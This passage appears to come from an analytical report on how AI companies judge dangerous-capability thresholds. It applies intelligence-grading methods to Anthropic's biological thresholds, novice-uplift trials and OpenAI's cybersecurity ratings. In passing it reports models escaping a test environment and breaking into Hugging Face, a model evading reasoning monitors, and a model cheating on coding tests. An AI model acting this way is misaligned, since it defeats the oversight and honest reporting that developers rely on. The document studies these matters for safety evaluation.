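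Anthropic's policy now has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). Its statements about CB-1 have become firmer. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the equivalent threshold. In June 2026, it wrote that it would "treat" a much stronger model, Mythos 5, as having CB-1 capabilities. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, it wrote that "we judge" the model has them, which is a claim about the model and not just a precaution.

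The novel-weapons threshold changed in substance. Until May 2026, it covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, but now a model has to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise to meet it. Anthropic said the new text would "better track the threat model of concern" and, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, presented the change as a clarification.

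The timing makes that description hard to accept. A few weeks later Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By August the company was applying the same reasoning to its models in general, reporting that they may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Under the old wording, Anthropic might well have had to say that its models crossed the threshold.

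None of this proves that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. A shortage of experts may be what stops most groups from developing a new weapon. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes. He also thinks companies should normally honour a threshold even when they have come to think crossing it is harmless, because they will be tempted to rationalize whenever a release is near. The practical stakes were moderate, because Anthropic keeps the ASL-3 protections either way but plans to extend them to a wider range of uses for a model over the CB-2 threshold.

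Anthropic revised its risk rating for a different reason. It rated the risk from its models as very low in February 2026, then corrected that to low in August because it had found a gap in the filters it introduced with Opus 4. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. A review by another Claude model flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still concluded that other similar gaps were more likely than it had thought.

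The company could therefore be right about what a model can do and still be wrong about the risk. The ratings are no easier to check than the thresholds. thezvi points out that no strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". By his account, Anthropic cites estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from novel weapons that range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, and calls the biological risk low but not negligible.

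### The Admiralty system

A grading system that British naval intelligence developed in the Second World War seems to suit this kind of mixed evidence. NATO countries and the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) still use it, according to Wikipedia's *Admiralty code*. An analyst gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information.

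| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | 1 | Confirmed |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The worst grades are E and 5, not F and 6. An E means that the source has a history of invalid information, whereas an F means that it has too little history for anyone to judge. The analyst is supposed to choose the letter for the source and the number for the information separately, because a source's record doesn't settle whether a particular report is true. With two grades, the 2002 estimate would have had to rate Curveball and his story separately, instead of using the one word "credible" for both.

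### Grading five items

The grades below are defensible, but another assessor could defend different ones.

| Evidence | Claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Opus 4 raised people's scores about two and a half times | C3 |
| Red-teaming | Opus 4 adds substantial risk in some parts of the process | C2 |
| Virology tasks | Opus 4 does much better than Sonnet 3.7 | F2 |
| Virology questions with images | Opus 4 beats the average expert on this test | B2 |
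| 33 weapons questions | Opus 4 is well below the level of concern | C4 |

The trial gets a 3 because the groups were small. The 33 questions get a 4 because the rest of the evidence points the other way and Anthropic considers the human marking unreliable. The numbers are fairly easy to assign when the claim is narrow. If the claim were that Opus 4 would help a novice make a real weapon, every item would get a 6.

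The letters are much harder to apply, because the source could be either Anthropic or the test. If it is Anthropic, which reported all five results, every result gets the same letter and the letter is useless. If it is the test, the scale does not fit, because its grades describe an informant's honesty, competence and past record. A test has no motive to deceive, but it can consistently measure the wrong thing. New tests also have no track record, so an honest assessor would give many of them an F.

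The virology result is the least useful item in the table, although it has the best grade. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, wrote the questions and published the experts' average score, and several AI companies use the test. But Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts, and Anthropic had considered that model safe to release under the older safeguards. The Opus 4 result is probably accurate, but it is almost no help in judging whether the new model crossed the threshold. Its grade doesn't reflect this because the Admiralty system doesn't grade relevance.

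Corroboration is also a problem, as it was with Curveball. Deloitte's staff did the red-teaming, marked the trial, wrote the 33 questions and helped to develop the virology tasks. Because the firm had a part in four of the five items, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources would be.

### How people read the grades

In 1975 Michael Samet ran experiments for the US Army's behavioural research institute on how officers used the two scales. The officers tended to treat the scales as linked. When they judged whether a report was true, they gave more weight to the number than to the letter, and they differed widely over what probability a given grade implied.

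Daniel Irwin and David Mandel argued in 2019 that such systems hide subjective judgement when they should guide it. In 2023 they and two colleagues published two experiments, in which 25 and 27 professional analysts saw combinations of grades and estimated the probability that the information was accurate. The more the letter and the number conflicted, the less the analysts agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers for the same combination.

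The samples are small, and the analysts saw the grades without the reports behind them, which may have made the task harder than it is at work. Still, the finding is a problem for anyone who wants to use the system on AI tests, because conflicting grades would be common, and those are the grades people interpret least consistently. A company with a stake in the result will often report a well-supported one, and an excellent outside team will sometimes run a trial too small to settle anything.

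Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, including Mandel (2025), asked 74 analysts and 175 people without that expertise to rate separately how accurate, informative, trustworthy and useful graded information was. These are different questions for an AI company too, as the virology test shows.

### Replacing the letter

For an AI company's evidence, short entries on independence, track record and the quality of elicitation would be more useful than a letter for reliability.

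*Independence* covers who designed, ran, marked and paid for the test, and whether they could have published an unwelcome result. The entry for the planning trial would record that Anthropic ran it with participants it had hired through two contractors, and that Deloitte marked the plans. It should also list the other items the same people worked on. It also matters whom the result favours. Opus 4's results committed Anthropic to costly safeguards, so there is less reason to suspect the company of skewing them, although a company may also benefit from a reputation for powerful models and for caution. The finding that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold suited Anthropic better, so it deserves closer scrutiny.

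*Track record* means whether earlier results from the test held up. Ideally, there would be evidence that high scores on a written plan correlate with success in a real laboratory. In May 2025 Anthropic did not have that evidence, and was still funding longer studies of how much practical skill matters. Weaker evidence would be a second marker giving the same score. The company's corrections to its own results are also part of the record. In the same system card, Anthropic corrected an earlier figure for how often Opus 4 cheated on impossible coding tasks when told not to, from 5% to 19%. The correction is a good sign of the company's candour, but it also gives some reason to doubt its initial figures.

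*Elicitation quality* was mixed in the planning trial. Participants had a model without safeguards and could use its research tools, but they had only two days and no coaching, while the official threshold at the time assumed up to a year. On one virology task, the final version of the model scored higher than the version without safeguards, which Anthropic had used to avoid refusals. Poor elicitation matters mainly when a result is reassuring, because a model that fails a test might have passed if the testers had tried harder.

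Assessors could keep the number for credibility if they attached it to one precisely worded claim, though Irwin and Mandel would prefer a probability that the information is accurate. Assessors should state separately how much the result would change the answer. The result on the virology questions with images would change it very little.

A company could make these entries uncheckable again by replacing them with adjectives. "High independence" is no clearer than "usually reliable", and there is no reason to expect readers to interpret it more consistently. "Deloitte marked the plans, and also wrote the 33 questions" is longer, but a second reader can check it.

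## Trials of novices with AI help: testing rival explanations

In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, people wrote plans that nobody had to carry out. Two larger studies from February 2026 come closer to what the thresholds describe. In one, novices worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, and AI did not significantly change how many finished. AI more than tripled novices' accuracy in the other study, where they answered hard biology questions on a computer.

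A company could cite whichever study suited it. ICD 203 requires analysts to consider alternative explanations, and intelligence agencies teach a method for this called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The laboratory trial is a good test of ACH because "no significant difference" can have several causes. In this section, a difference is "significant" if chance alone would rarely produce one that large.

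The first trials of this kind, in 2024, also tested planning. RAND, an American research organization, had small teams plan biological attacks with and without a chatbot, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Those with GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was significant. The models were weak by today's standards, and RAND's teams also had requests refused, so a null result had more than one possible explanation.

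### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to work with AI and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology.

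Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions and no human help. They worked on harmless stand-ins for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

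The range is so wide because almost nobody finished. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of people would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. With the success rate they actually saw, they calculate that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

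The trial is more informative about how many novices can succeed at all. A rough 95% range for the AI group's success rate is 2% to 13%. A company worried about one novice in four succeeding would have learned that these models probably did not bring novices to that rate in 156 hours of work. A company whose threshold was a doubling of the success rate would have learned very little from the same nine successes.

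Other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but this is limited evidence because the steps follow one another and a group that leads early will tend to stay ahead. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all.

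The result surprised experts and successful forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 of them for predictions beforehand, and the median prediction was that 12% of the novices would finish without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. When 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the result, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

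### Questions on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. The novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it.

Accuracy rose about three and a half times, which is a large effect. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, and a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87. Odds compare successes with failures, so when accuracy rises, the odds ratio is larger than the ratio of the success rates.

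On SecureBio's virology test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts averaged 22.2%. The comparison with experts is biased in the novices' favor because novices had up to 90 minutes for each question, while experts had 15 to 30.

The sample is also weaker than the total of 57 suggests. Ten people without science backgrounds did all the written and multiple-choice work, which was six of the eight task sets. They alternated between working with and without AI, so each served as their own comparison, but the researchers did not randomize the order. The other 47 did the coding tasks, and the researchers assigned them at random.

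| | Laboratory trial | Computer study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Assignment | Random | Random for 47, alternating for 10 |
| Time | 156 hours over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours per task |
| Models | Mid-2025 | Mostly the first half of 2025 |
| Success without AI | 6.6% of people finished | About 5% accuracy |
| Success with AI | 5.2% of people finished | Over 17% accuracy |
| Estimated effect | Success rate multiplied by 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | Odds multiplied by 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |

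### Why the results differ

Both groups of researchers offered participants OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for at least part of the study, Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models does not explain the difference in results. Both also used the internet without AI as the baseline, so that does not explain it either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This probably explains part of the difference, but the laboratory trial also had a digital part, and AI did badly there.

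To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces and method, which they could do entirely on a screen. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people then succeeded, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reported a re-examination of the notebooks and chat transcripts by SecureBio and RAND. Many people had requested the right pieces along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used an approach that could have worked. The AI models had frequently given incorrect advice.

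Of the 29 people who chose a workable approach, 12 succeeded (41%), compared with 12 of the 56 overall (21%). Practical skill still mattered, because 17 people with a workable approach failed. The 41% may overestimate how many of the others would have succeeded with good advice, since the people who chose correctly may have been more able to begin with.

The form of the tasks matters as well. A test question supplies the relevant facts and often a list of possible answers, but a novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask. Choosing the wrong DNA can also waste weeks, whereas a wrong answer on a test loses one mark. In the computer study, AI gave no advantage on the long virology task, where people scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they had given everyone the key paper, so there was much less to search for.

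### Heuer's eight steps

Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, set out ACH in a book published in 1999. He was worried that analysts pick the first explanation that seems good enough and then collect evidence for it, as the CIA later did with the aluminium tubes. His method has eight steps:

1. List all the plausible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see things differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including anything you would expect to see but don't.
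3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it fits each hypothesis.
4. Refine the matrix by rewording or adding hypotheses, and set aside evidence that fits all of them.
5. Take one hypothesis at a time and try to disprove it. The most likely one is the one with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most for it.
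6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few items, and what would follow if they were wrong.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is, not just the favourite.
8. Name future observations that would change the conclusion.

The third step contains the central idea, which Heuer called diagnosticity. Evidence is useful only if it fits some hypotheses better than others. His example was a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but hardly helps a doctor decide which illness it is. The evidence that the tubes could work in centrifuges had the same weakness, because the tubes could also work in rockets.

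### A matrix for the laboratory trial

The matrix below covers four explanations for the lack of a significant difference. The models may have given little help. The sample may have been too small to detect a real effect. The participants may have used the models badly. The tasks may have left out the steps where AI helps most, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. The marks in the matrix are judgements, and another analyst could defend different ones.

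| Evidence | Little help | Sample too small | Poor use | Wrong tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2% finished with AI and 6.6% without | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps | Weakly against | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| People who used AI more did no better at growing cells | Fits | Fits | Weakly against | Fits |
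| AI often gave wrong advice on a step done on screen | Fits | Fits | Fits | Weakly against |
| AI more than tripled novices' accuracy in the computer study | Weakly against | Fits | Weakly against | Fits |
| AI models alone often beat novices with AI in the computer study | Weakly against | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The headline result fits every explanation in the table, so it cannot show which one is right. The preference for YouTube also fits more than one. Participants may have preferred it because people learn laboratory work by watching, or because they did not know how to question an AI model. Hong and colleagues also report that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine, which suggests poor use, but the number of images people uploaded did not predict success at growing cells.

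"Sample too small" wins by Heuer's rule because nothing in the table counts against it. That is partly because the hypothesis is vague about how large an effect the trial could have missed. The trial could very plausibly have missed a doubling, but the 95% range rules out a fivefold increase. A hypothesis about a missed effect needs a figure for the size of the effect, just as a threshold does.

The matrix has other faults. Heuer's rule works best when only one hypothesis can be true, but all four here could be true together. Adding up the marks would also count the computer study twice, because its results fill the last two rows and most of them come from the same ten people.

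The method helps most here at step 4. "Little help" covers two explanations: that laboratory work depends on practical skill, which no chatbot can supply, and that the 2025 models gave bad advice. The difference is crucial for a company with a new model, because the first explanation might hold for years and the second only until models improve. The transcripts are the best evidence for separating the two, and they partly support both. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence that a 2026 model is safe.

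### Experiments on the method

ACH appears in official handbooks in both the US and Britain, but researchers have tested it only a few times. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared analysts who had just learned ACH with analysts from the same cohort who had not. Both groups estimated the probabilities of several hypotheses in a problem with a known correct answer. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but slightly less accurate in its final probabilities. The researchers got far better results than ACH did by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly and then averaging them across analysts, which reduced the error by 61%.

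*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the written work of 50 analysts randomly assigned to use the method (ACH) or not. Those trained in ACH did not follow all its steps, and they were less likely than the others to use information about how common each possibility was to begin with. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring what one already believes, was mixed, and ACH may have made judgements less consistent. This was the same experiment as in the 2018 paper, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

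Two other experiments had similar results. Martha Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020), Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 people cases in which the reliability of the evidence varied, as it does with AI tests. The probabilities given by people who used ACH were no more coherent than those given by people who used no technique. A smaller study from 2008 found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only among people without experience in intelligence analysis.

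One reason for the poor results lies in Heuer's fifth step. Dhami and colleagues point out that ACH departs from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities, when some hypotheses are much more likely than others at the start. Suppose that a new model scores unexpectedly well on a test. From experience, the company thinks it nine times as likely that the model has really improved as that the test questions leaked into its training data. It then finds a pattern of answers that is twice as likely if the questions leaked. Bayes' theorem says to multiply the odds:

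9/1 × 1/2 = 9/2

The chance of a real improvement is now 9 in 11, or about 82%. An analyst who only counts evidence against each hypothesis would find one item against real improvement and none against a leak, and so would choose the leak.

Defenders of ACH argue that it encourages critical thinking, and that a well-defined probability problem is a poor test of it. In the probability experiments, the researchers supplied the hypotheses, so the results could not show whether ACH helps people think of ones they had missed, which was a large part of Heuer's purpose. Heuer also valued the matrix as a record, because two analysts who disagree can find the exact row on which they differ. If the analysts skipped steps, the experiment tested their training as much as the method.

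The first two replies are somewhat persuasive, because these experiments did not measure those benefits. The third is weaker, because AI companies' staff are busy too, and a method that newly trained analysts do not follow is unlikely to work better in the weeks before a product launch.

### What to keep for threshold decisions

The experiments support part of ACH, but not using its matrix to choose the answer. The ACH group's one clear advantage was in judging which information was useful. A company could therefore still list rival explanations and look for evidence that distinguishes them, but drop the counting and give a probability for each explanation it has to rely on. ICD 203 would allow this, because it requires analysis of alternatives but doesn't specify ACH.

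The best time to draw the matrix is before the trial, while the company can still collect the evidence to fill it. If poor use of the model is a plausible explanation, the company can add a group with more training. To distinguish bad advice from poor manual skill, it can have the model do the on-screen steps alone and check the answers. It can also calculate the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect. If that is larger than the effect that would worry the company, it can record in advance that a null result will not count as reassurance.

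Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is a recent case where such a record would help. Reflection, an AI developer, ran a small trial of whether novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better with its Beam model than with another company's model, Kimi K3. Reflection reports that the result was not statistically significant and acknowledges the small sample and the lack of laboratory work. A very small trial would probably produce that result whether or not Beam gives more help. Even a precise finding of no difference would show only that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3, and Kimi K3 could itself help an attacker.

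Larger trials are affordable but slow. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. He proposes a new trial about every six months, which companies could use to check whether their quicker tests still predict anything. He adds that this makes sense only where a company can tighten safeguards after release, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the model itself.

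No repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public yet. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters, who expected about 7% of the AI group to finish in a 2026 repeat, barely more than in 2025. The forecasters answered before Rodriguez and colleagues reported how much of the failure came from bad advice.

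## OpenAI's High and Critical ratings: separating confidence from likelihood

OpenAI has rated some models High or Critical because it judged that they were over the threshold, and others because it could not tell and wanted to be safe. The second kind of rating, a precautionary designation, is often a sensible way to choose safeguards, but OpenAI doesn't reveal in its announcements how likely it thinks the model is to have the dangerous ability.

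### ChatGPT agent and biology

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first system OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. A system meets that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could give. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the system met this threshold, but was taking a precautionary approach. The rating required stronger security and safeguards against misuse, including a two-stage monitor that OpenAI later copied for cybersecurity.

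OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats that model as High in biology because the company had done the same for the rest of the GPT-5 series. In the card's test results, every model scored below the median expert with a doctorate (42%) on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but above the median expert on SecureBio's virology questions. The card does not make clear whether OpenAI had come to believe that its models were over the High threshold or still could not tell.

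### GPT-5.3-Codex and cybersecurity

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of security flaws that matter in practice.

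OpenAI studied past attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, running an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It has a test for each skill, with a pass mark it calls a canary threshold. OpenAI describes passing all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. It matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional hacking puzzles. On simulated networks, it solved 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for the older model. A scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded once in 16 tries. On the consistency test, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for the older model.

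OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. If OpenAI based that judgement on the consistency test, a difference of about three attempts out of 102 separated the two ratings. The card's text gives no pass mark for any of the three tests, so a reader cannot tell how close either model was to the cutoff.

OpenAI acknowledged that the puzzles measure isolated skills, the consistency test covers only web applications, and the simulated networks lack the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. Irregular, a security company that tested a near-final version, found that the model could not complete any of its multi-stage scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls High "a conservative deployment posture". On Irregular's other challenges, the earlier GPT-5.2 did as well as the newer model or better in all three categories, although Irregular tested it with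 different software.

OpenAI concluded that it lacked definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule that out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, left out that qualification when he announced the model. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

Because of the rating, OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for harmful attacks, monitored conversations and tracked suspicious accounts. It also required people who often used the model's more sensitive functions to verify their identity. OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether the rating required anything else.

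### The Midas Project's complaint

The framework also lists safeguards against misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI broke its own commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. California law now requires large AI companies to keep such commitments. Nolan reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026) that OpenAI rejected this reading of the framework and was confident that it had complied with the law.

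The dispute was over one table in the framework. In the column of required safeguards, OpenAI lists protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of any model rated High in cybersecurity, with no further condition. In the column beside it, OpenAI describes the risk that a model might get around its controls if the model had hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It called its wording ambiguous and promised to clarify it.

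The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, because the column that sets the requirements has no such condition. OpenAI's reading does make sense given the safeguard's purpose. But OpenAI published its clarification in the system card for the model that the clarification exempted, so outsiders could not easily tell whether OpenAI was explaining what the rule had always meant or excusing a failure to follow it.

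OpenAI's reading still required a judgment about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have evidence of this, but also that it had no robust tests for it and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an older model already led public benchmarks for working alone. OpenAI's own card partly supports this objection. In it, OpenAI interprets the results on simulated networks as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy" and reports that US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours.

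OpenAI therefore used opposite burdens of proof in the same document. It applied safeguards against hacking because it could not rule out that the model had the ability, but did not require safeguards against misalignment because it had not found evidence of autonomy. It may have had a good reason for the difference, since it considered misuse by outsiders the more immediate danger. But it presented the decision about misalignment as a finding about the model, when it was also a choice about what to do without good evidence.

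### Astra and the Critical threshold

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

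Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that several safety experts thought the models had met this standard. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading but saw room for dispute over the phrase "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but it did not explain which part of the Critical threshold the attack had failed to meet.

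The announcement was mainly about GPT-6 Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the attack. OpenAI had concluded the night before, on 6 August, that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. In February the same kind of finding had led it to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but this time it did not formally treat Astra as Critical. It tightened security, paused work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, and extended its monitoring.

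The difference matters because the framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. If OpenAI had followed its February practice, that requirement would have applied to Astra from early August. OpenAI could reply that it specified the safeguards almost at once, and it did slow down considerably. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned training run was on hold while smaller ones continued. It also reports that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

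On 1 September OpenAI wrote, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". The evidence was much stronger than for GPT-5.3-Codex. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

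This was a good use of a rival explanation, but OpenAI did not specify which of the two conditions Astra had met. Its summary resembles the first condition but omits the phrase "of all severity levels". The announcement describes success against one browser and one operating system, but the threshold requires "many" systems. Astra may well meet the threshold, but readers have to guess how OpenAI interpreted the wording.

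OpenAI released the model two days later and at first limited its most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. By then, most of the doubts OpenAI acknowledged were about the safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and that it could sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to try.

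### Three things in one sentence

In February, OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High but would treat it as High. That position mixes how likely the model is to be High, how good the evidence is, and which mistake would be worse.

"Cannot rule out" means only that the model's probability of being over the threshold is not close to zero, and "no definitive evidence" means only that it is not close to 100%. OpenAI could have thought the probability was 10% or 80%.

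The quality of the evidence is a separate matter. Evidence can fail to be definitive because the tests are poor, or because good tests put the model close to the threshold. Better tests could change the answer substantially in the first case but probably not much in the second.

Putting safeguards on a model that doesn't need them costs OpenAI money and hinders security researchers doing legitimate work, while leaving them off a model that does may help criminals carry out attacks on a much larger scale. No test can settle which mistake is worse, but a company that considers the second far worse should apply safeguards even when it thinks the model is probably under the threshold.

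Precautionary designation lets a company protect people without waiting for proof. Anthropic also used it with Claude Opus 4, when it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold. But nobody can learn much from the designation afterwards. If a company treats five models in a row as High, outsiders cannot tell whether the probability of having crossed the threshold rose from 10% to 80% or stayed the same. The company's statement is also almost impossible to prove wrong, because "we could not rule it out" remains true whatever the model turns out to be capable of.

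### Abbottabad and COVID-19

Intelligence agencies have had the same trouble, despite having rules about it. In spring 2011 President Barack Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where the CIA thought Osama bin Laden might be living. According to Mark Bowden's book *The Finish* (2012), the leader of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95%. Many others said about 80%, CIA deputy director Michael Morell said 60%, and some went as low as 40% or 30%. Obama concluded that the chance was about even.

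The officials had seen much the same evidence. Morell had lived through the Iraq weapons failure and thought the circumstantial case in 2002 had been stronger than the one for Abbottabad. His 60% therefore seems to have reflected his distrust of that kind of evidence as well as what the evidence suggested. Distrust is a good reason to lower an estimate, but the officials' estimates would have been easier to compare if each had given a probability and then said how much they trusted the evidence.

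Obama made the problem worse by calling the odds a coin flip. He was right that nobody knew whether bin Laden was there, but uncertain evidence doesn't make the probability 50%. The simple average of the four estimates, 95%, 80%, 60% and 40%, is about 69%. Bin Laden was there, although one outcome can't show whose estimate was best.

The agencies gave confidence levels but no percentages when they assessed the origin of COVID-19. In 2021, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint assessments, favoured a natural origin with low confidence. The FBI favoured a laboratory accident with moderate confidence, and others did not choose. In January 2025 the CIA, which had been undecided, said with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one.

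Readers could take "low confidence" to mean that the CIA thought a laboratory origin improbable, when it had said the opposite. Even those who understood the term couldn't tell whether the CIA put the chance at 51% or 75%. They also couldn't tell whether the FBI thought a laboratory accident more likely than the CIA did, or just had more confidence in its own evidence. Under ICD 203, analysts should not combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence of an assessment, as the CIA's statement did.

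The agencies may also have disagreed less than the headlines suggested. An agency that put the chance of a laboratory origin at 45% and one that put it at 55% would appear on opposite sides, even though they held almost the same view.

### Friedman and Zeckhauser's repair

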